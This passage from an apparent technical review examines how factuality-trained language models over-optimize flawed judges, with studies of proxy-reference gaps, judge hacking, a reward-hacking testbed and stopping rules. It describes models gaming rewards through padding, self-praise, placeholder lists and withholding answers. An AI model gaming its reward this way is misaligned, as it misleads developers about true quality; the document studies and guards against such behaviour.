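These methods estimate what the annotators would have said if they had labelled every claim. If annotators wrongly accept some claims, the bias identity applies to them too. Suppose their only mistakes are accepting 10% of the base model's false claims and 25% of the trained model's, because the trained model's errors are more plausible. If true precision is 0.60 for the base model and 0.70 for the trained model, the annotators' labels would average 0.64 and 0.775, and the corrected gain would be 0.135 instead of 0.10. More labels from the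 same annotators would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

Human labels also don't remove definition gaps, because the annotators answer the same question as the judge. Suppose 6% of the base model's claims are true but off topic, and padding raises this to 14% in the trained model. Factual precision still rises by 0.10, but the share of claims that are both true and relevant rises only from 0.54 to 0.56.

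With relevance labels, the developer can estimate this second figure by counting a claim as 1 only if it is both supported and relevant. Prediction-powered inference remains valid even though the judge never assessed relevance. The judge's scores predict the new labels less accurately, so the interval may be wider.

Measuring missing facts and abstentions still requires rating whole responses. The developer should report the corrected gain along with how many prompts each model answered.

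## Tracking the gap during training

The checks so far compare a model before and after training, so they can miss what happens during it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example using an invented model with only five possible outputs, so that every average is exact. As optimization against a flawed proxy gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. Someone who checked only the start and the end would see a gain of 0.09 and miss the much better version in between.

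Researchers call this over-optimization. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, so testing it on new prompts exposes the problem. An over-optimized model earns higher proxy scores on new prompts too, but the proxy no longer matches the goal. To detect this, a developer needs both a proxy score and a reference score at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

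### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at every point would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preference labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and recorded the larger reward model's score along the way. They optimized either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

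They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the reference score R set to 0 at the start, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast the score improves at first, and β how quickly further optimization erodes the improvement. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

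best-of-n: d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run:

| d | KL divergence | Reference score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

The scores at divergences of 4 and 64 are similar, so a single check could not distinguish a model that is still improving from one that peaked much earlier. By a divergence of 148, the model is no better than when it started.

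For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, or n ≈ 147. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses would then give a score of 0.66, hardly better than choosing the best of 4 (0.64). Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n scores using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, then under mild assumptions the true reward still rises with the proxy score on average, but by a smaller amount. They attribute most of the decline to proxies that fail on text unlike their training data. Similarly, a falling reference score suggests that a factuality judge is making systematic errors.

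KL divergence is not a reliable warning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, but the logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007. None of these checkpoints showed an early rise in accuracy.

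### What later work changed

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. When the limit on divergence was loose, models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model was less prone to this, and it showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the related methods.

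Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted the quality of its summaries. This matters for offline factuality training such as FLAME, because DPO produces no judge scores as it runs. The developer has to save checkpoints, generate responses from each, and score those responses with both judges.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data behind the proxy. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

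√min(K, log M)

where K is the limit on KL divergence and M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, more divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. More data helps slowly: raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25%. The formula fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences. But it can't set a limit for a factuality judge that is simply a prompted language model, because such a judge has no M.

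### A check every 20 steps

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe a protocol that developers could adapt for factuality. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. The reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another family, which costs about twenty times as much and so was affordable only for periodic checks. Every 20 steps, they did the following:

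1. The current model answered prompts outside its training set: 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, and 368 from ResearchQA, a set of research questions.
2. Both judges graded the same answers with the benchmarks' rubrics, which shared no criteria with the training rubrics. (Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had reused the training rubrics.)
3. The researchers recorded the reference score, the proxy-reference gap, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted, and the reward on the training prompts.

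The last number shows whether training is still working. Without it, a method that merely slowed learning could appear to prevent over-optimization. The gap also differs from the share of criteria accepted only by the training judge, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap. Few canceled at step 600 of the main medical run, when the training judge alone accepted 41.5% of criteria and the reference judge alone accepted 2.5%.

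In that run, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. At each step, rubric dropout removes a random set of criteria from the reward, using the same set for every response to a prompt, so the model can't count on any one criterion always earning credit. The results for the model with 8 billion parameters, in percent, were:

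| | Medicine, ordinary | Medicine, half dropped | Science, ordinary | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Reference score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap, steps 400–600 | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Accepted only by training judge, steps 400–600 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

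Dropout reduced the decline but barely raised the peak. Saving the ordinary model at its peak would have given a better reference score than training longer with dropout. That peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, though, so it tends to overstate the model's true score somewhat. The training reward alone gave no reason to stop early.

A reference judge that is always too strict lowers its whole curve but can't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. By the measured-precision identity, if both judges' error rates are constant and TPR exceeds FPR for each, their curves must rise or fall together. The curves moved in opposite directions, so at least one judge's error rates must have changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's error rates might have changed, but they also found the late answers full of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In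 science, every late answer from the ordinary run reached the length limit. Nearly all their configurations are single runs, so small differences between them may be chance.

### Rising acceptance without better answers

In some runs the reference score barely rises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems against eight language-model judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang checked accuracy on 200 held-out problems every five or ten steps. No pairing gained more than 0.04 in accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, even at its best checkpoint. The judge's acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

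| Model and judge (parameters) | Judge's acceptance, step 0 → 150 | Accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| 0.5 billion, Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 1.5 billion, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers to check whether the judges were the problem. The larger model gained 0.054 in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller one gained 0.022, which could be due to chance, so its flat accuracy may have been due more to the model or the short training run than to the judges. A control like this is useful whenever a developer has some prompts with known answers.

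Some apparent progress also depended on how the model chose its words. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 pairings on the training responses, which the model sampled at random from its probabilities. Wang tested four of these pairings on held-out problems at step 50. For the smaller model and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, accuracy had risen by 0.13 with random sampling but by only 0.004 when the model always chose the most likely next token. In all four, the main effect of training was that random sampling more often produced answers the model already favored. A factuality curve should therefore use the same sampling settings throughout, preferably those that users will get.

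To time the exploitation, Wang computed how far the judge's false-positive rate had moved from its starting value towards 1:

fooled fraction = (FPR now − FPR at start) / (1 − FPR at start)

In the earlier example where the FPR rose from 0.20 to 0.65, the fooled fraction is 0.56. In Wang's pairings, the fraction typically reached 0.3 between steps 13 and 49, so a first check at step 100 would have come too late. More accurate judges tended to end with lower fooled fractions, but among judges of about the same size from three families, the final fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

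### A testbed with known biases

Exploitation can also begin much later. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a known bias to a judge:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise, so the difference between the reward and the ordinary score is exactly how much the model has exploited the bias. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets with four biases each, and it exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

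To date the onset, the researchers required that the average gap exceed a threshold and that, at the same time, the feature appear in a minimum share of the highest-scoring responses. They smoothed both signals over five steps, tried 12 combinations of thresholds, and used the most common result. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478, so a run that looks healthy at step 300 may still go wrong. The 12 combinations agreed to within 4 steps for one bias but differed by 142 for another. Features that occurred more often in good answers early in training tended to have earlier onsets.

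None of these three studies tested a factuality judge. A judge that searches for evidence may reject false claims that Wang's judges, which saw only the solution, would have accepted, so the onset steps and the size of the gap may not carry over. The measurements are easy to adapt, though. Both judges should label the same extracted claims, and the report can then give the share of claims that only the training judge accepted. Because the onsets varied so widely, it makes sense to check often at the start of training and continue until the end.

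### What to log

Factuality runs also need measurements that reveal definition gaps:

| Measurement at each checkpoint | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|
| Supported and total claims per response | Higher precision from saying less |
| Length in words | Padding, very short answers or answers cut off at the limit |
| Share of responses that abstain | Avoiding difficult prompts, or no longer admitting ignorance |
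| Share of claims relevant to the prompt | True but off-topic material |
| Share of claims that repeat another claim | Repeated credit for one fact |
| Share of responses the judge fails to score | An average over a changing set of responses |

Answer length can drift in either direction. Chen and colleagues had to reward detail to prevent very short answers, whereas *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes long and redundant ones. Answers can also get shorter without the model abstaining more often. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FAITH, the model drifted towards one-word answers but never declined a question. The reward model accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer, so one word can be enough.

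If a reward has several terms, the developer should log each one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate credit for searching, citations and correct format. Its training score held at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. About 88% of its answers still looked grounded in sources.

Responses that the judge can't score are easy to overlook. Suppose the judge scores 950 of 1,000 responses before training, with a mean of 0.62, and 800 afterwards, with a mean of 0.70. The mean of the scored responses rises by 0.08, but if each missing response could score anything from 0 to 1, the change across all 1,000 could be anywhere from −0.08 to +0.17. The developer should find out why the judge failed and also report the score with failures counted as zero.

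### Spreading human labels over checkpoints

Human labels can show whether the reference judge's errors are changing. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 examples from all the checkpoints of one run, in which GPT-5-nano had compared the trained model's response with a reference response. Two of the paper's authors then judged all 200 independently. They agreed with each other on 78% and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. The trained model won 70.0% and 71.5% of the comparisons by their judgments, slightly more than the 68.5% it won by GPT-5-nano's.

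These results support GPT-5-nano's average over the run, but pooling the checkpoints hides any change during training. The judge could have been too strict early and too lenient later with a similar average. If the run had ten checkpoints, each would have about 20 labels, enough to estimate agreement only to within about 19 points. The run also used the researchers' own remedy and showed no sign of over-optimization, so the labels don't test the judge on the outputs where checking it matters most.

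Splitting labels between the first and last checkpoints measures the overall change in a judge's bias more precisely than spreading them evenly, but it would miss a bias that grew and then shrank. With the disagreement rates from the previous section's example, 300 labels would measure the change to within about ±0.095 if split between the two ends, and to within ±0.15 if spread evenly over 11 checkpoints and fitted with a straight line. With 600 labels, a sensible plan is to put 200 on the starting model, 200 on the checkpoint intended for release and 200 across the rest.

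Using the same prompts at every checkpoint keeps changes in prompt difficulty from looking like changes in the model. Annotators should see outputs from all checkpoints in random order, without the step number, so that their standards don't shift along with training. In an audit for CHERRL, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 responses this way, split equally among the periods before, around and after onset. All five agreed on 71% of the responses.

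Reading a few outputs from each checkpoint may not be enough. In the same study, a language-model monitor read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time, and missed the problem in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early and late outputs and choose what to read next found it in all six.

### When to stop

A developer who releases the checkpoint with the highest score on the reference curve is optimizing against the held-out judge, if only weakly. Suppose 30 checkpoints all have a true score of 0.55, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.02. The highest of the 30 measured scores will average about 0.59. Grading the same prompts each time reduces this bias, because the checkpoints then share some of their measurement error, but doesn't eliminate it.

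Repeated tuning causes a larger version of the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that was tuned on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but matched only 51.9% of them on the full set of 54 cases. Likewise, if a developer reruns training with a new reward whenever the reference curve looks poor, the held-out judge's errors begin to influence the model.

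Keeping the stopping decision separate from the final test avoids most of this:

1. Before training, fix the maximum number of steps, the checkpoint interval and the stopping rule.
2. Use one held-out judge and one set of prompts to monitor the run. Reserve another judge, other prompts and the human labels for the final test.
3. Stop when the average reference score over the last three checkpoints is more than two standard errors below the best earlier three-checkpoint average. Keep the middle checkpoint of that best group.
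4. Run the final test once, on the starting model and the chosen checkpoint, and report the result.

The number of prompts determines how small a decline this rule can detect. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, a single comparison with 300 prompts has a standard error of 0.017. Two standard errors are then about 3.5 points, so a decline of about 3 points, like the one in Yang and colleagues' medical run, might not trigger the rule. With 1,000 prompts, two standard errors are 1.9 points.

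Some stopping signals need no held-out judge. Fu and colleagues pass the reward through a logistic function so that it levels off, and they suggest stopping at the plateau, where they found that the model still performed well. This signal depends on the logistic function, because with the unmodified reward the proxy score often kept rising while quality fell. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early, ending the run at a lower divergence without improving the reference score available at that divergence. Neither method checks whether the training judge's verdicts are true, so the final test is still necessary.

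If the gain on the final test is smaller than the gain measured by the monitoring judge, the developer should report the smaller gain. Trying another checkpoint after seeing the result would turn the reserved prompts into a second monitoring set, and the next test would need new prompts.

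## Published gains compared with human ratings

Only FactTune, the oldest of the six factuality training methods compared in this section, has human ratings of the trained model's answers. The other developers relied on automatic judges, and several evaluated their models with essentially the same judge that had supplied the reward.

### FactTune

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write short biographies and answer medical questions. The training judge was FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to split each response into claims and a small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, to compare the claims with Wikipedia. For each of 296 people, the researchers sampled ten biographies and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred in every possible pair. This gave 45 pairs per person, or about 13,300 in total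 before they discarded ties. The medical questions gave a similar number. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

To check the result, they hired crowd workers at roughly $16 to $18 an hour. Each worker saw a prompt, a response and the title of the Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the facts in the response and the incorrect ones. The comparison covers the Llama-1 model before and after DPO:

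| Task | Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | +0.252 |
| Biographies | Human-rated accuracy | 0.582 | 0.846 | +0.264 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | +0.272 |
| Medical questions | Human-rated accuracy | 0.662 | 0.838 | +0.176 |

On biographies, human-rated accuracy rose by 0.012 more than FActScore did. On medical questions, FActScore rose by 0.096 more than human-rated accuracy, so about a third of the FActScore gain did not appear in the human ratings.

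The medical FActScore was 0.128 below the human rating before training and still 0.032 below it afterwards, so the final score was not inflated relative to the human rating. The judge started out stricter than the workers, and training removed most of the difference.

A judge with constant error rates understates a real gain, so it can't produce this pattern if the human ratings are exact. Either the judge's error rates changed, the workers made enough mistakes to shrink the gain they measured, or the judge and the workers were counting different things.

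The last explanation is plausible, because FActScore rejects any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support, while the workers counted incorrect facts. Suppose they gave true claims that were missing from the article the benefit of the doubt. The following invented breakdown would then reproduce the published medical figures almost exactly:

| Out of 100 claims | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 53 | 81 |
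| True but missing from the article | 13 | 3 |
| False | 34 | 16 |

If the model has become more accurate and has also learned to keep to what Wikipedia covers, FActScore could give 0.53 and 0.81 without a single wrong verdict, while the workers give 0.66 and 0.84. Labels on individual claims could show whether this happened, but the workers gave only two totals per response.

Counting by response causes other problems. One worker might count "born in London in 1815" as one fact and another as two, and either count could differ from the number of claims GPT-3.5 extracted. The workers also used the same encyclopedia as the judge, so an error in the article could mislead both.

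The published ratings have no confidence intervals. If workers had rated 50 medical answers from each model, and the difference between judge and worker ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25 across answers, the 95% interval for the extra 0.096 would be about ±0.098, so it could be due to chance. The gains themselves are much larger and would be hard to explain by chance.

The rated answers may not be typical either. In the main results for the same two models, FActScore on medical questions rose from 0.630 to 0.707, a gain of 0.077, compared with 0.272 on the rated answers. The main results also required medical claims to be relevant, but that rule can only lower a score, so it doesn't explain why the starting model scored higher there. The gain of 0.176 in human ratings is therefore a poor estimate of the improvement on the full medical test. For biographies, the gain in the main results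 was 0.244, close to the gain in the human comparison.

### GPT-4's error counts and a second reward

Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the factual errors in each response, and found that the average counts for different models correlated highly with FActScore's. GPT-4 was largely independent of the training judge, whose verdicts came from a Llama model. But a correlation between averages shows only that models with fewer errors on one count tended to have fewer on the other. It would be just as high even if FActScore overstated every improvement by half.

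The researchers concluded from the two checks together that the improvements did not come from exploiting their evaluation. Alongside the results, they make a narrower claim, that the models do not suffer from "extreme reward overoptimization". The evidence supports the narrower claim well. Human-rated accuracy rose substantially on both tasks, which would be very unlikely if the model had mainly learned to exploit FActScore. But the evidence doesn't rule out a moderate amount of exploitation on medical questions.

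Very short answers don't explain the gains. The trained Llama-1 model's biographies contained slightly more correct facts than before training (14.8 against 13.8) and far fewer incorrect ones (3.8 against 12.2). The style also changed in ways that neither FActScore nor the workers' counts would measure. GPT-4 judged the trained model less conversational on 77.5% of 40 questions, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

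Another experiment in the same paper works as a partial check, although the researchers designed it for a different purpose. They trained a second set of models without using Wikipedia at all. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. FActScore's verifier had no part in this reward, so it was a held-out judge for these models:

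| Model and task | Before | Trained on confidence | Trained on FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 0.568 | 0.783 | 0.812 |
| Llama-1, medical | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.707 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 0.701 | 0.846 | 0.895 |
| Llama-2, medical | 0.635 | 0.704 | 0.783 |

On biographies, models never trained against FActScore gained 75% to 88% as much as models that were, compared with 16% and 47% on medical questions. The rest of the gain may come from exploiting FActScore, or from Wikipedia being a better guide to medical facts than a small model's confidence. Either way, the biography gains look more reliable than the medical ones, as they do in the human ratings.

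The ratings above come from the 2023 preprint. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) changed the headline results in the conference version. They report 53% fewer errors than Llama-2-Chat on biographies (58% in the preprint) and 50% fewer on medical questions (40% in the preprint).

### Earlier checks in summarization and radiology

Before FactTune, summarization researchers had used human raters to evaluate training with similar rewards. Summaries are easier to check because the rater has the source document. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to summarize radiology reports, with a reward for matching the facts in a reference summary. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to write reports on X-rays,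 with rewards for naming the same clinical findings as a reference report and describing them consistently. Both papers report improvements on automatic measures and in human evaluation.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write general summaries, using a reward from another model that estimates whether the source implies the summary. Human raters also found the trained model's summaries more faithful. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported a less reassuring result in *Helping or Herding?*. Combining several reward models reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors.

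### Rewards that are also the reported metric

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, used a pipeline built on GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia both to label training data and to produce their main result. They trained with a version of KTO that also learns from single sentences. A response counted as good if its F1@100 exceeded 0.75, and a sentence only if the judge accepted every claim in it. For Gemma-2B, a small open model, the scores changed as follows:

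| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1@100 | 61.7 | 86.5 |
| Factual precision | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Claims per response | 66.8 | 135.1 |

Nearly all of the gain came from writing more. If the number of supported claims had stayed the same, the rise in precision would have added less than one point to F1. Judging by the averages, unsupported claims also rose from about 15 per response to about 28. Huang and Chen acknowledge that their method mainly increases the volume of output. Longer answers were appropriate because the test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, but only readers could judge whether the additional 68 claims were useful.

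The researchers also withheld half of the topics from training. A model trained on the other half scored 72.2 on the unseen topics and 76.5 on the familiar ones, while the starting model scored about 61 to 62 on both. This is good evidence against overfitting but not against over-optimization, because the same judge scored both sets. In a separate FActScore test on biographies, which also used GPT-3.5, precision rose by a similarly small amount, from 57.0% to 59.8%.

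FLAME is similar, though its reward and reported metric are not identical. Lin and colleagues built their final reward from a Llama model that splits responses into claims and another that checks them against Wikipedia. They measured the results with FActScore, using a verifier that also relies on Llama and Wikipedia. FLAME scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for ordinary training that rewarded only instruction-following. Errors per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, and correct facts rose from 24.6 to 25.9.

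The comparison between the reward judge and people used responses that other models had written. The judge's ranking of those responses by number of errors had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking. Ignoring ties, the judge and the people ordered about 67% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. A judge this noisy can still provide a useful training signal, but its modest agreement with people makes human ratings of the trained model more important.

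The link between reward and metric is less obvious in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which calls its method KLCF. The researchers sampled answers from the starting model and had Qwen2.5-72B check the claims against Wikipedia. They turned the accepted claims into checklists of facts that a good answer should include, and used Qwen's verdicts to train a smaller reward model that estimates whether a claim is true. The model being trained earned credit for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the smaller model rated as true.

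Qwen2.5-72B then judged the factuality results on all four benchmarks. It never scored a response during training, but if it tends to accept some false claim, that claim can enter the checklist, be rewarded in training and be counted as correct in the final test. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained from its pretrained state, FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, while precision on LongFact rose only from 68.5% to 70.4%. The smaller increase doesn't show where exploitation occurred, because both figures depend on the same judge.

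### Changing the judge for the final test

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues, used the same method to judge factuality in training and in the final evaluation, but with different models. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims. The final evaluation used the original VeriScore, which has its own fine-tuned extractor and verifier. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims per response rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

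They describe the change of verifier model as partial evidence that the trained model had not overfitted to one version of the judge. The evidence is only partial because the original verifier is also a Llama model, and both versions search the web and apply the same rules about what to count. They acknowledge that a model trained against VeriScore could learn VeriScore's quirks, and that their study "lacks human validation". Amatya and colleagues later retrained a model with this method and tested it independently.

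*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by a different group, Chen, Asai and colleagues, changes the judge more thoroughly. The model family, the unit of text and the question all differ between training and the final test. In training, Qwen3-32B compares the whole response with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. In the final test, GPT-4.1 extracts the claims and GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the evidence supports each one.

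They also trained a model with a VeriScore reward for comparison. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

The final test used the same instructions for extracting and checking claims as the VeriScore reward, which should have favored the model trained with that reward. The model trained with the binary reward still did better, so its gain is unlikely to come mainly from quirks of Qwen3-32B. The remaining risk is that Qwen3-32B and the GPT models accept some of the same false claims.

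Much of the improvement came from the model saying less. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, the model abstained on 55% of questions after training. The published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. Most users would probably welcome this change, but the model didn't learn new facts and only got better at withholding wrong answers.

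The binary reward's definition also has a gap, because an answer can avoid contradictions by saying almost nothing. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty prevented this. They also stopped training if performance fell by more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability. This precaution is sensible, but it means they selected the reported model partly by its scores on those tests.

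### What the added reward terms achieved

Chen and colleagues and the KLCF researchers each compared a reward for factuality alone with one that included other terms. They also had a GPT model choose between the trained model's answers and the starting model's. The precision figures for KLCF are FActScores, its preference figures come from LongFact, and its models here started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B:

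| Study | Reward | Factual precision | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Precision | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Precision and detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* | FActScore | 57.6% | 29.6% |
| *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* | Full KLCF reward | 55.7% | 79.3% |

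In both studies, the reward that produced the highest factual precision also produced the answers that the GPT judge rated lowest. In Chen and colleagues' study, adding a reward for detail made the problem worse, because the model filled its answers with true but general statements. Adding a reward for relevance reversed this, and precision was less than two points lower than when it alone was rewarded. Chen and colleagues trained their main model with rewards for precision and relevance only.

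Chen and colleagues matched the lengths of preference pairs in the offline version of their training, but this helped less. The resulting model had a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the online model's. It made slightly more supported claims than the starting model (25.7 against 23.5), so length matching did prevent a loss of detail, but the GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

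As a related safeguard, Lin and colleagues discarded any factuality pair whose two responses differed by more than half a point, on a five-point scale, in how well they followed the instruction. Their final model won 51.2% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained one, so the factuality gain came with no visible loss of helpfulness.

Language models made these preference judgments, and they often favor longer answers. The full KLCF reward produced much more detailed answers than the FActScore reward, so some of the lead in the table may come from this preference for length. Ratings from human readers could show how much.

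### Who checked what

The table shows which methods had a separate factuality check. General preference tests don't count as held-out factuality judges here because a judge can prefer an answer for its style or detail.

| Method | Training judge | Judge for the reported factuality results | Held-out judge or human check | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune, Tian and colleagues | FActScore with a Llama verifier | The same | Both: GPT-4 and crowd workers | Relevance check on medical claims in the evaluation |
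| FLAME, Lin and colleagues | Llama models with Wikipedia | FActScore with a Llama verifier | Neither | Pairs matched on instruction-following |
| FactAlign, Huang and Chen | GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | The same | Neither | Recall in the reward, general preference data |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues | VeriScore run on Llama-3.3-70B | VeriScore with its original models | Partly held-out judge, no human check | Relevance term, length-matched pairs in the offline version |
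| Binary reward, Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | Held-out judge, no human check | KL penalty, early stopping |
| KLCF, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* | Reward models based on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts | Qwen2.5-72B | Neither | Recall term, length penalty, general quality reward |

KLCF is a borderline case because GPT-4.1 ranked whole answers by factuality and comprehensiveness together, so a win could reflect either. The version trained from the pretrained model won 94.6% of its comparisons on LongFact, although its precision had risen by only two points. Greater comprehensiveness probably accounts for most of those wins.

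Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of human ratings to cost, citing the FActScore paper's estimate of $4 per response. At that price, checking the starting and trained models' responses to all 183 biography prompts would cost about $1,460. The models' longer answers on other subjects would cost more per response. But checking the biographies alone would have shown whether people saw a rise in precision similar to the one VeriScore measured on them, from 25.9% to 47.1%.

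## Independent re-tests of factuality-trained models

Developers usually measure the gains from their own methods. Amatya and colleagues instead repeated the training for five methods that other groups had published. These were FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH, and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. KnowRL and FAITH train models mainly on short questions with known answers.

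The researchers first rebuilt each of the five methods as its paper describes, using the original code, data and trained models where the developers had released them. They then applied all five to the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the results with the same judges. This second test was necessary because no starting model or test set appears in all five papers, and the metrics differ, including in how they treat refusals. The researchers could not fully reproduce the published results of any method, and no method clearly beat the starting model on the common tests.

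### Repeating the original experiments

| Method and measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, lead over ordinary training on biographies (FActScore) | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training (AlpacaEval) | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B (F1@100) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model on SimpleQA | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
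| FAITH, precision gain from reinforcement learning | +1.20 | +0.33 |

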